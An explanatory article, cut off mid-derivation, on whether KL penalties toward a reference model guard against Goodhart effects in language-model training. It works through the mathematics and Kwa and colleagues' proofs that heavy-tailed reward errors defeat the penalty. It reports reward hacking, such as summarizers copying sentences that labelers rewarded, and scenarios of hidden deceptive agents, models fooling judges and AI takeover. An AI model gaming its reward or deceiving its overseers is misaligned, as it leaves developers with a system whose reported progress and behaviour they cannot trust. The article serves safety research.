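# Does keeping a trained AI close to a reference model prevent catastrophic Goodhart effects?

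## How training with a reference model works

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage, so for a fixed prompt the model defines a probability distribution over responses. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a system by scoring what it does, a rule that picks actions with certain probabilities is called a policy.

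Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text. Many then train it again by reinforcement learning, so that its responses score well on some measure of quality. The measure never matches exactly what the developers want, and a model optimized hard enough for it can behave in ways nobody intended. One common safeguard is to keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, called the reference model, and penalize the trained model for moving away from it. Researchers disagree about how well the penalty protects against unintended behavior. Much of the disagreement is about how the errors in the score are distributed and which model is used as the reference.

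### The reward and its error

Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary or a kind reply, so developers use human judgments to train a model that scores responses. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked labelers to pick the best of four continuations of a text, then trained a second network, the reward model, to give the chosen continuation a higher number. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline that uses pairs instead. It assumes that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. Under this assumption, people choose the higher-scoring response 73 percent of the time when the rewards differ by one point, and 95 percent of the time when they differ by three. Only the difference between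 the rewards affects the probability, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary.

Call the learned score the proxy reward, U, and what the designers really want the true utility, V. The error X is whatever separates them:

U = V + X

Ziegler's team ran into such an error when training a model to summarize news articles. The trained model copied whole sentences from the article 98 percent of the time, and labelers still preferred its output to summaries written by people in 84 percent of comparisons. The team suspected that labelers were relying on a shortcut, because checking for copying is quick and copied sentences are usually accurate. If so, the part of the reward given for copying itself, rather than for a better summary, belongs to X.

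The general problem is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Picking responses for high U favors both high V and high X. If X is noise unrelated to V, some of the selection is for lucky noise, and the true utility is lower than the score. This shortfall need not do harm. Overoptimization is worse, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true one.

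### KL divergence

With no penalty at all, the best policy is easy to describe and useless. It puts its entire probability on the single top-scoring response, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, and it does so even if the reward is perfect. Something has to hold the distribution open, and the usual choice is a charge for Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π for the trained policy and π₀ for the reference policy. Then

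KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where the sum runs over all responses y. In words: draw a response from the trained policy, work out how many times likelier it is there than under the reference policy, take the logarithm, and average over many draws. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, read the quantity as evidence. Someone who watches the outputs and wonders which of the two policies is producing them will gather, on average, this much evidence for the trained policy when the trained policy is in fact the source.

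Take a model with only two possible responses to some prompt, one polite and one rude. The reference policy gives the polite one 99 percent of the time, and training moves the odds to fifty-fifty. The divergence is

0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ −0.34 + 1.96 ≈ 1.61 nats

The rude response, now fifty times more likely than before, accounts for the entire KL divergence. Suppose instead that the reference policy gives both responses equal probability and that training reduces the rude response's probability to zero. A response with zero probability under π adds nothing to the sum. The polite response's probability doubles from 1/2 to 1, so the total is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

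More generally, if training removes responses that made up a share p of the reference policy's output and scales up the rest in proportion, the KL divergence from the reference policy is −ln(1 − p). This stays small unless p is close to one. The divergence can be far larger when the trained policy adopts responses that the reference policy rarely or never gave. If the reference policy had given the rude response one time in a million, training the model to give it half the time would have produced a divergence of 6.2 nats. If the reference policy had never given that response, the divergence would have been infinite.

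The direction of the KL divergence matters. KL(π‖π₀) penalizes outputs that the reference policy would rarely give, which is why Cohen and colleagues call it a "safety-conscious" way of enforcing closeness. It barely penalizes lost variety. A policy can drop answers that made up half of its former output, and the divergence will rise by less than one nat. Ordinary training on examples uses the opposite direction. Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training that the samples then come from the data and the model is on the right of the formula, so the model is penalized heavily for leaving out anything the data contain and has to spread its probability to cover all of it.

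### The objective and its optimum

The KL-penalized objective is to choose π so as to maximize

E[U(y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where E is the average over responses drawn from π. The coefficient β is a price, in points of reward per nat of divergence. Ziegler's team gave several reasons for paying it. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few outputs, and it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is still valid. In their tasks on writing style it also kept the text coherent and on topic, since the labelers were judging only style.

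The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Both terms are averages over π, so they fit under one average:

E[ U − β ln(π/π₀) ] = −β · E[ ln( π / (π₀ · exp(U/β)) ) ]

The expression π₀ · exp(U/β) looks almost like a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all responses and divide by it:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(U(y)/β) / Z

Substituting π\* turns the objective into β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimum. This tilted distribution is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(U/β), then rescaled. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

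In the earlier example, the reference policy is rude one time in a hundred. If the reward model wrongly scores the rude response one point above the polite one, the optimal policy depends on β as follows.

| β | Factor exp(1/β) on the rude response | Its probability at the optimum | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% | 2.1 |
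| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 4.6 |

The error is the same in every row, but it does little damage at β = 0.5 and dominates the policy at β = 0.1. A response with probability zero under π₀ always has probability zero after the tilt.

Real training only approaches this optimum. In a test with a known reward function, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the highest reward achievable at each level of divergence. After two million samples, their trained policies were well short of it, though longer training closed most of the gap. A proof about π\* is therefore about the policy that maximizes the objective, and a particular training run may stop at a different policy.

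### Fixed price or fixed budget

Developers can keep β fixed during training. For summaries, Ziegler's team used 0.1 on news articles and 0.03 on Reddit posts. With β fixed, the amount of drift depends on the reward. Any policy that beats the reference policy on the objective must have gained at least β points of reward per nat of drift, so with β = 0.1, a policy that gains 5 points can drift at most 50 nats. If the reward has no upper limit, neither does the drift. Doubling every reward score has the same effect as halving β.

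A KL budget caps the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, at say 10 nats, instead of charging a fixed penalty per nat. Training looks for the highest proxy reward within that cap. For well-behaved rewards, the best policy is again a tilted distribution, with β set so that the KL divergence equals the cap.

Ziegler's team also built a controller that sits between the two. They had noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made the runs hard to compare. So they chose a target and let β chase it:

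e = (KL − target) / target, clipped to lie between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 · e)

With a target of 10 nats and a current divergence of 11, the error e is 0.1 and β rises by 1 percent. At 15 nats the error would be 0.5, but the clip limits it to 0.2, so β rises by 2 percent, the largest change possible in one update. A run stuck far above its target needs about 35 updates to double β. The controller therefore pushes the divergence toward the target without strictly enforcing it. According to Lambert, practitioners later went back to a small fixed β, and many recent recipes drop the penalty entirely.

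### Tokens add up

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. The divergence over a whole response is therefore the expected sum of the divergences at each token. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token would be hard to notice at any single step, but it adds up to 10 nats over a response of 1,000 tokens.

Best-of-n sampling illustrates how much selection a given KL divergence allows. This method draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The resulting policy has a KL divergence from the reference of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. This bound is 0.64 nats for n = 4, about 6 for n = 1,000, and about 10 for n = 60,000, so 10 nats allows a great deal of selection. A reinforcement-learning run at 10 nats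 has not necessarily selected that hard, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect. They warn against using KL to compare the two methods.

An average per token also doesn't show where the drift occurs. Ten nats over 1,000 tokens could mean a small shift at every token, or a shift of a full nat at ten tokens and none at the other 990. Comparing published totals also requires knowing the response length. Ziegler's team aimed for 6 nats on descriptive writing and 10 on positive sentiment, but their continuations were only 24 tokens long, so the larger target allowed about 0.4 nats per token. For an agent that acts over many steps, a limit on the whole episode is much stricter than the same limit applied to each response separately.

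### Heavy and light tails

Whether the penalty can contain the error X depends on how often X takes extreme values when the responses come from the reference policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the standard definition: X is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0,

exp(t·x) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

A random variable X is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. For example, if X follows the power law P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x above 1, it exceeds 5 once in 125 draws on average and 10 once in 1,000. X is light-tailed if the chance shrinks at least exponentially fast, as it does for the normal distribution. A normally distributed variable exceeds its mean by more than 5 standard deviations about three times in ten million draws, and by more than 10 less than once in 10²³ draws.

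The exponential is the natural dividing line between light and heavy tails because the tilt is itself an exponential. Z is the average of exp(U/β) under the reference policy. When U is heavy-tailed, that average is infinite at every β, and the formula for π\* no longer defines a distribution. This is how heavy-tailed errors can defeat the penalty, as Kwa and colleagues prove. A model that writes responses of limited length can produce only finitely many, so strictly speaking its rewards are bounded and their tails cannot be heavy. Kwa and colleagues count a reward or error as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

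### Which reference policy

"Close to the reference policy" means different things in different papers because they use different reference policies. Korbak's team describes the reference policy as a raw pretrained model, which predicts text of every kind, good and bad. A misconception that half of all people hold will show up in such a model's output, and staying close to the model does nothing to remove it.

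More often, the reference policy has already been fine-tuned. Rafailov and colleagues take it to be a model fine-tuned on high-quality examples of the task. Gao's team used a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. Ziegler's team used pretrained GPT-2 for most of their summaries and a version fine-tuned on books for the style tasks.

Cohen and colleagues analyze an idealized case, a perfect Bayesian predictor of what certain people would do next, given a record of everything they have done so far. Nobody can build this predictor because the computation is intractable, but it represents the limit that better and better imitation would approach. The people are the trusted policy, and Cohen's team trusts them only to avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue. The penalty measures distance to the model that imitates these people rather than to the people themselves.

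## The argument that staying close to a human-like model is safe

In outline, the optimists' case is that a model trained to predict human writing mostly produces the kinds of things people write, and people almost never do anything that would bring about a catastrophe. If the KL penalty lets training move such a model only a short distance, the trained model should give better answers and otherwise behave much as it did before. The parts of this argument come from several authors, who were often addressing other questions, and some of them reject parts that others contributed.

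### Training as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley supply the mathematics. Their Bayesian reading makes the tilted distribution a posterior, which by Bayes' theorem is proportional to the prior probability times the probability of the evidence. For any two responses a and b,

π\*(a)/π\*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) · exp((U(a) − U(b))/β)

A modest error in the reward can't make a response common if the reference policy almost never gives it. Suppose the reference policy gives a plain answer 20 times as often as a witty one, and the reward model scores the witty one 0.3 points higher. With β = 0.1, that difference multiplies the witty answer's odds against the plain one by e³, or about 20, so the optimal policy gives the two answers equally often. If the witty answer were a million times rarer than the plain one under the reference policy, it would still be about 50,000 times rarer under the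 optimal policy.

When statisticians can't compute a posterior directly, they often use variational inference, which searches for the closest distribution among those they can compute. Korbak's team shows that KL-penalized training is variational inference with π\* as the posterior. Developers can then ask separately whether π\* is the distribution they want and whether training got close to it.

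If the reward has a maximum, U_max, one can sample from π\* without any training by drawing responses from the reference policy and keeping each with probability exp((U − U_max)/β). The kept responses follow the tilted distribution exactly. The reward changes only how often each response appears, so π\* cannot produce a response that the reference policy never would. This rules out very little, because a language model normally gives every response some probability, however small.

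In an example from Korbak, a model trained without the penalty earned a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 for anything else. It learned to repeat the word as often as it could, even though one mention earned the full reward. With the penalty, the optimal model would multiply the reference model's probability of every text that mentions Paris by the same factor, so ordinary sentences about Paris would stay far more common than strings of repetitions.

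Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues apply this result to safety in *Interactions with other approaches*. They want to use language models purely as predictors, and they worry that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of training Ziegler's team did, could turn a predictor into an agent. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that the trained model still predicts text as the pretrained model would, given that some condition holds. For instance, a reward of 1 when a camera image contains a cat and 0 when it doesn't would give a model that predicts images given that they contain a cat. They write that a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true if Korbak's result holds in practice.

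They also suggest making the reward correspond to a clear condition by having people estimate the probability q(y) that a response has some property, such as being true, and using ln q(y) as the reward. With β = 1, the tilt then multiplies π₀(y) by q(y), as Bayes' theorem does when conditioning on the response being true. If people think one response is 90 percent likely to be true and another 60 percent, the odds shift toward the first by a factor of 1.5.

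At lower values of β, the same estimates have a much larger effect. With β = 0.1 the factor becomes 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, as if the response had passed ten independent checks for truth. With β = 0.02 it is 1.5⁵⁰, more than 600 million. A reader commenting on the piece by Hubinger and colleagues suspected that real penalties are about this weak, so that training resembles an update on a pretend dataset in which every example appears 50 times. The Bayesian formula is correct at any β, but using a small β amounts to counting one fallible judgment as overwhelming evidence.

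Even when training produces a conditional of the reference policy, developers may not know which one. Hubinger's group points out that rewarding helpfulness could produce predictions of a helpful AI or of an AI pretending to be helpful, since both would score well. They also note that reinforcement learning often causes mode collapse, in which a model settles on a single high-reward way of answering when the theoretical optimum would keep several. They think real training may also depart from the theory in other ways that matter more for safety.

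### What the penalty is for

Korbak saw the Bayesian reading as a reason to stop calling the penalty a hack. In the online discussion, Paul Christiano, one of Ziegler's co-authors, broadly agreed with the analysis but still thought that staying close to the original distribution was "more of a hack". He thought the ideal policy usually has no randomness, because a model that can tell which answer is best should give that answer. He argued that someone who wants ten varied answers can reward variety, and has little reason to think that closeness to web text will produce the right kind. He would rather work out what people care about and optimize that.

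He did see two practical uses for the penalty. It keeps the model exploring different responses during training, and it makes the policy change slowly enough for the reward model to keep up. More speculatively, he thought it might also help a human overseer with limited abilities keep up. None of these uses requires the original distribution to be good.

Korbak replied that staying close to the reference model might be valuable in itself. He suggested that web text may already be roughly aligned with human preferences, and that developers may only want to adjust it a little. Training would then split into learning the distribution of web text and learning how to adjust it. The second task should be easier than learning good behavior from scratch, because the reward model would only have to work on text that resembles web text. He also suggested that a good Bayesian should keep some prior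 rather than trust a reward model blindly. However, his own paper starts from the problem that pretrained models write offensive, biased and false text, so web text can be only very roughly aligned.

Another participant gave a more pessimistic argument for staying close to existing data. Christiano's approach depends on people eventually being able to give good feedback on hard questions, including whether a model is telling the truth. Anyone who expects that effort to fail will have to train on flawed feedback, and staying close to the data is then an important protection against optimizing for the flaws. The participant added that closeness to the data is not a hack if the goal is to predict the world well.

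Jacob Hilton, one of Gao's co-authors, thought the choice of method mattered less. He expected any reasonable way of raising reward while limiting change to work, as long as training changes the policy only a small amount. For example, he thought that well-tuned proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far the policy moves in each update, could work without the separate KL penalty. But many small updates can add up to a large change, so his argument depends on the total change staying small.

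In Gao's experiments, an explicit penalty gave more proxy reward at the same KL divergence but no more true reward. From this, Hubinger and colleagues similarly concluded that having some limit on divergence probably matters more than its exact form, and that stopping training at a chosen divergence may do about as well as a penalty. However, they don't think Korbak's proof covers such substitutes for the penalty.

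Korbak thought much of the disagreement came from differences in what people want from a language model. Staying close to human knowledge may be valuable in itself to people who want a knowledge base that converses and reasons sensibly, but it may be useful only as a means to people who want a decision-maker that acts in the world and see language only as a way to build one. His view therefore implies that the case for closeness is weaker for agents.

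### Whether an imitator of people could be dangerous

Korbak's suggestion only helps if the reference policy is safe to begin with. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that a similar policy probably is safe, namely a highly advanced system trained only to do what people would do, with no reward to maximize. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. A system that took control and then let everyone die would be easy to tell apart from a person. Training pushes an imitator to be indistinguishable from people, so a capable one would be very unlikely to do this.

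There is no record of how a person with total control over everyone else would behave, so the claim about extinction rests on what people seem to want. That claim is plausible, but the same reasoning is less reassuring about tyranny, which people with far less power have often chosen.

Most of the essay rebuts six arguments that such an imitator would nonetheless be dangerous. Several of these describe a hidden agent that forms inside the imitator and steers it toward goals of its own. In the version that Cohen and Hutter adapt from Hubinger and others, the hidden agent works out that it is in training and imitates people faithfully so that training won't alter it. After deployment it pursues its real goal. Cohen and Hutter give two replies:

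- During training, the hidden agent's choices have never had a visible effect beyond the network's own computation. It has no need to think of itself as part of a world that continues after the network gives its output, and so no reason to plan for deployment.
- Some other part of the network must do the actual imitating, and the hidden agent's only useful job is to approve the result. A fixed "yes" would do that job equally well, so training should gradually put those parameters to better use and the agent would degrade.

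The essay acknowledges that the second reply depends on how the network is built and isn't conclusive. It also notes that the original examples of this kind of deception involved reinforcement-learning agents, not imitators. This makes the essay harder to use in defense of the KL penalty, because KL-penalized training is reinforcement learning.

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, raised the separate worry that a predictor might learn "achieve this goal" instead of "achieve this goal as a person would", because the first is often a simpler idea, and then pursue the goal by any means. Cohen and Hutter answer that even very thorough human work looks nothing like seizing control of the world to guarantee success, and that a system clever enough to seize control should also be able to notice this difference in its data.

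Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued that a system that can simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter agree that it might, but argue that a simulated plan is only an intermediate result. A system could work out which emails a person would send to get a factory built, but the factory wouldn't be built unless something sent them.

The essayist Gwern Branwen describes a scenario in which a model comes to predict its own outputs as the early chapters of a story about a superintelligent AI, and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so a faithful imitation of that author won't contain a plan that works. Their reply addresses takeover, but a model playing a hostile character could still do less severe harm. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) discusses a related danger, that models trained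 on what people write about AI can come to behave as that writing describes, for better or worse. The paper questions the common assumption that pretraining leaves a fairly neutral model whose values come mainly from later training. If habits from pretraining last, a penalty for leaving the reference policy helps preserve both the good and the bad ones.

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argue in *AI is easy to control* that human values can't be very complex, since children learn them within a few years. They also argue that an AI that learns morality first will want to help people keep it moral as it becomes more powerful. A critical response, *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, objects that a system can know what people want without wanting it too. It adds that when training replaces a network's algorithms with more capable ones, nothing makes the new algorithms keep the old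 ones' goals. The KL penalty does discourage such changes, but only to the extent that they change the model's outputs during training.

A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) expects optimists to argue that a model built on human imitation could keep human-like goals while reinforcement learning made it superintelligent. Cohen and Hutter don't make that claim. They end their essay by contrasting imitators with reinforcement-learning agents that plan over the long term, which developers train "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". They want governments to restrict the spread of such agents.

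### The four premises

Together these arguments give a case with four premises:

1. The reference policy almost never does anything catastrophic.
2. A small KL divergence keeps catastrophic behavior rare.
3. The proxy reward is accurate for responses like those the reference policy gives.
4. The improvements that developers want fit within a small KL budget.

If the reference policy is safe and a small divergence from it preserves that safety, the trained model is safe even with a bad reward, though it may be no more useful than before. The claims about the reward and the budget are meant to show that safe training can also be worthwhile.

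Cohen and Hutter hold that a good enough imitator of people would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. Korbak's suggestion about web text and Pope and Belrose's claim about values support a similar conclusion. Hubinger and colleagues are more cautious, because a predictive model may predict not only people but also AI systems. They worry in particular that it could start predicting a malign superintelligence. They also note that the direction of the KL divergence in pretraining does little to stop a model from producing text no person would write. If a model copies the human distribution perfectly except that it reserves 1 percent of its probability for such text, its pretraining loss is only 0.01 nats worse than that of a perfect copy. Good prediction on average is therefore weak evidence that a model's rare outputs are safe.

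A small limit on KL divergence can't keep catastrophes rare by itself. Suppose the reference policy does something catastrophic once in a billion episodes. A trained policy that did it every time would have a divergence of at least ln(10⁹), or 20.7 nats, which a limit of 10 nats forbids. But a policy that did it once in a hundred episodes could have a divergence of only about 0.15 nats. Optimists therefore also have to assume that the reward doesn't favor catastrophes. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.2, if catastrophic responses scored 4.1 points above everything else, the optimal policy would choose them about half the time.

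Hubinger and colleagues recommend a bounded reward partly because it limits the size of the update. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.2, the optimal policy can make any response at most e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as before. The one-in-a-billion catastrophe would then happen at most about once in 6.7 million episodes. This protection also depends on β. At β = 0.05, the same scores would allow a factor of nearly 500 million. Cohen and Hutter are confident in imitators, but in a paper with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell they argue that a KL constraint to a Bayesian imitator is not a reliable way to control an advanced reinforcement-learning agent.

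Korbak's argument relies most directly on the reward being accurate near the reference policy. Christiano's is similar, but he wants the reward model to stay accurate near the current policy as it changes, wherever it started. Hubinger's group expects rewards to make sense only up to a point, after which maximizing a judge's confidence could mean fooling the judge. The copying in the summaries from Ziegler's team shows that the reward can be wrong even when a penalty limits drift. That error was mild, roughly as the optimists would predict.

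How much training can improve a model within the allowed divergence depends on how often the reference policy already does what developers want. Selecting for a quality that one response in a thousand has requires 6.9 nats of divergence. If a correct solution to some research problem turned up once in 10³⁰ responses, selecting for it would require 69 nats. Korbak's description of adjusting web text a little implies that most useful gains require little divergence, and Hilton's comment explicitly concerned models that training changes only slightly. Hubinger's group sees little reason to expect a pure imitator to become more capable than the people it imitates. A predictive model might go further by predicting people more capable than any it has seen, but it still couldn't exceed what some conceivable human could do.

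Developers who want more than that have to allow more divergence or lower β, and both make high-scoring responses more common. The optimists' case then depends on how often a very high score is a mistake. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are heavy-tailed, they can dominate the score even with a small KL budget.

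## Why heavy-tailed errors defeat a KL penalty

Suppose training raises a response's probability from q under the reference policy to a larger value p. The KL divergence rises by about p · ln(p/q), and the expected proxy reward rises by p times the response's advantage in score. For a given p, the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the response's rarity under the reference policy, so a response a thousand times rarer than another adds only 6.9p nats more. If the rarer response also scores a thousand times higher, it can yield far more reward per nat of divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the score is heavy-tailed, this ratio keeps growing further out in the tail, so a policy can reach any level of expected proxy reward with almost no divergence.

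### The power law, worked through

For now, X is the whole score and follows the power law from earlier, P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x above 1. The mean score is 1.5. Only one response in a billion scores above 1,000, and those responses average 1,500.

Now change the policy so that 1 percent of its responses score above 1,000. Above the threshold, multiply every response's probability by the same factor, and do likewise below it with a different factor. The mean rises by about 0.01 × 1,500, or 15 points. Since there are only two factors, the KL divergence has only two terms:

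0.01 · ln(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/(1 − 10⁻⁹)) ≈ 0.161 − 0.010 ≈ 0.15 nats

If the threshold is raised to 1,000,000, the reference policy exceeds it once in 10¹⁸ responses. Raising that chance to one in 100,000 again adds 15 points, because the responses above the threshold now average 1.5 million. The divergence is only 0.0003 nats.

The table repeats the calculation for two other tails. The middle one, exp(−√x), comes from a Weibull distribution. It counts as heavy because it eventually falls more slowly than any exponential, though faster than any power law.

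| Chance of exceeding x | Threshold | New chance of exceeding it | Gain in mean score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/x³ | 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1/x³ | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |
| exp(−√x) | 1,000 | 1% | 10.6 | 0.26 |
| exp(−√x) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 0.01 |
| exp(−x) | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 9.9 |
| exp(−x) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 10 |

With the exponential tail, moving probability to higher scores doesn't reduce the number of nats needed for a given gain in the average. A score a thousand times higher adds a thousand times as much to the average per unit of probability, but it also takes a thousand times as many nats. The best policy for this tail is a tilted distribution, which still needs 7.6 nats to gain 10 points.

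Raising β does not solve the problem under the power law. At β = 0.1, the penalty on 0.0003 nats is 0.00003 points. At β = 1,000, far above any value Ziegler's team used, the penalty would be 0.3 points, still much less than the gain of 15. If some larger β made the penalty exceed this policy's gain, some policy with a higher threshold would still gain more than its penalty.

### Theorem 1

Theorem 1 gives the general result for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores Q with a finite mean. For any target M, however high, and any ε > 0, however small, there is a distribution of scores P with a mean above M and KL(P‖Q) < ε.

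The proof uses the same construction as the example. Let the scores be shifted so that Q has mean zero, and let F̄(t) be the probability that a score drawn from Q exceeds t. For a constant c and a threshold t > c, the proof builds P by scaling the part of Q above t to have total probability c/t and the rest to have total probability 1 − c/t.

*The mean.* The construction moves probability c/t − F̄(t) from scores at or below t to scores above t. The scores above t average more than t. The others average less than zero, since the two groups together average zero. The mean therefore rises by more than

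(c/t − F̄(t)) · t = c − t·F̄(t)

Because Q has a finite mean, t·F̄(t) shrinks to zero as t grows. In the limit, the mean rises by at least c. (In the power-law example c was 10, and the gain was 15 because scores above t average 1.5t.)

*The divergence.* As before, there are only two terms:

KL(P‖Q) = (1 − c/t) · ln( (1 − c/t)/(1 − F̄(t)) ) + (c/t) · ln( (c/t)/F̄(t) )

The left-hand term goes to zero, because both 1 − c/t and 1 − F̄(t) go to one. The right-hand term is at most (c/t) · ln(1/F̄(t)), because c/t is less than one. Only the next step uses the assumption of heavy tails. By the definition of a heavy-tailed distribution, for every a > 0, F̄(t) is larger than exp(−a·t) once t is large enough. Then ln(1/F̄(t)) is less than a·t, so the right-hand term is less than (c/t) · a·t = a·c. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the right-hand term also goes to zero, and so does the divergence.

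To finish, choose c large enough to carry the mean past M, then t large enough to bring the divergence below ε.

If the construction raises the chance of exceeding t to 1/t^0.8 instead of c/t, the mean grows without limit as t increases, while the divergence approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues use this probability in an illustration with a similar tail. For the power law above, a threshold of one million gives a gain of 24 points for 0.0005 nats. At a threshold of 10¹⁵, the gain is 1,500 points for less than a ten-billionth of a nat.

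The underlying result predates its use in AI. Risk analysts in finance often compute the worst expected loss over all models within some KL divergence of a reference model. Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015) showed in *What's in a ball?* that this worst case is infinite when the reference model is heavy-tailed, however small the allowed divergence.

A mixture of two distributions shows how a tiny KL divergence can allow an infinite mean. In the lighter-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding x is 1/x³ for x ≥ 1. In the heavier-tailed one it is 1/x, which makes the mean infinite. The KL divergence of the heavier distribution from the lighter one is only 0.9 nats. A mixture that draws from the heavier one once in a thousand times, and from the lighter one otherwise, has a divergence from the lighter one of at most 0.0009 nats, and its mean is still infinite.

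*EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) likewise finds that a KL limit around a model with a finite mean can allow models with an infinite mean. Kruse and colleagues call this worst case overly pessimistic, so they propose other divergences. Their objection is reasonable for an analyst, because nothing pushes the real distribution of losses toward the worst model within the limit, whereas reinforcement learning does push a policy toward high scores.

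### From scores to language models

A language model chooses tokens, so a developer can't directly reassign probability among scores. Theorem 3 shows that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any M and ε there is still a policy with an expected score above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε.

We can construct a new policy by multiplying the reference policy's probability of each whole response by one of the two factors from Theorem 1, depending on whether the response scores above t. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between the new policy and the reference policy is the divergence between their score distributions plus the average divergence between their distributions over responses that share a score. The second term is zero because responses with equal scores have their probabilities multiplied by the same factor. The divergence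 over responses therefore equals the divergence over scores, which Theorem 1 shows can be made as small as required.

We can then turn this distribution over responses into a policy by giving each possible next token its probability under the new distribution, given the text so far. The policy gives every whole response exactly its new probability, and its token-level divergences add up to the same total, which is below ε.

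Suppose that in the power-law example, every response that scores above the threshold of 1,000 begins with one odd token. The reference policy picks this token one time in a million, and one in a thousand of the responses that begin with it scores above 1,000. The new policy picks the token 1 percent of the time and then almost always produces a response that scores above 1,000. The other 99 percent of the time, it writes just as the reference policy would. The KL divergence is 0.15 nats, as before, with 0.082 from the odd token's higher probability and 0.069 from the later tokens.

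The theorem assumes that the chosen token fully determines the next state and that the score depends only on the finished text. Both assumptions hold when a reward model scores a single response, but they often fail for an agent acting in an uncertain world. Such an agent can change how likely it is to take each action, but not how likely outside events are. For example, a trading agent whose rare huge rewards come from market booms can't make booms more common. The proof therefore doesn't carry over directly to such agents, though a similar problem arises if some action reliably earns an enormous mistaken reward.

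### Corollary 1 and the true utility

Corollary 1 extends the result from the proxy reward to the designers' true utility, V. If V is light-tailed and errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, there are policies whose divergence goes to zero and whose expected proxy reward goes to infinity, while their expected true utility approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's.

By Theorem 2 of the same paper, a small divergence allows only a small change in the mean of a light-tailed quantity. If true utility is light-tailed, the new policy can't have much more of it than the reference model, so almost all the added reward has to come from the error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The argument doesn't assume that the error and the true utility are independent.

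The word "catastrophic" overstates the result. On average, the resulting policy is about as useful as the reference policy. In the example with the million-point threshold, 99,999 responses in 100,000 are ordinary, and how much harm the rest do depends on what the reward model is overrating. The optimists' premise that a small divergence keeps rare behavior fairly rare still holds. Their claims about usefulness are less well supported, because a high proxy reward and a small divergence together don't guarantee that training has improved anything.

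El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing a measure is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. Independently of Kwa's team, they also found that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure.

The outcome depends on how the gap relates to the goal as well as on the tail. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the gap and the goal are independent. In one of its examples, the goal is light-tailed, the gap is heavy-tailed, and large gaps tend to occur where the goal is low. Pushing the measure up then drives the goal down to its minimum. With this dependence, a heavier tail slows the decline.

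True utility V can also be heavy-tailed, as trading profits often are. Theorem 1 then applies to V, so some policies very close to the reference policy achieve enormously higher utility. Others have the same proxy reward but no extra utility, and a KL limit does not distinguish between the two groups.

### The missing optimum

The Bayesian reading of KL-penalized training runs into the same trouble through Z, the average of exp(U/β) that normalizes the tilted distribution. Responses that score above x contribute at least exp(x/β) · P(U > x) to this average, so

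Z ≥ exp(x/β) · P(U > x) for every x

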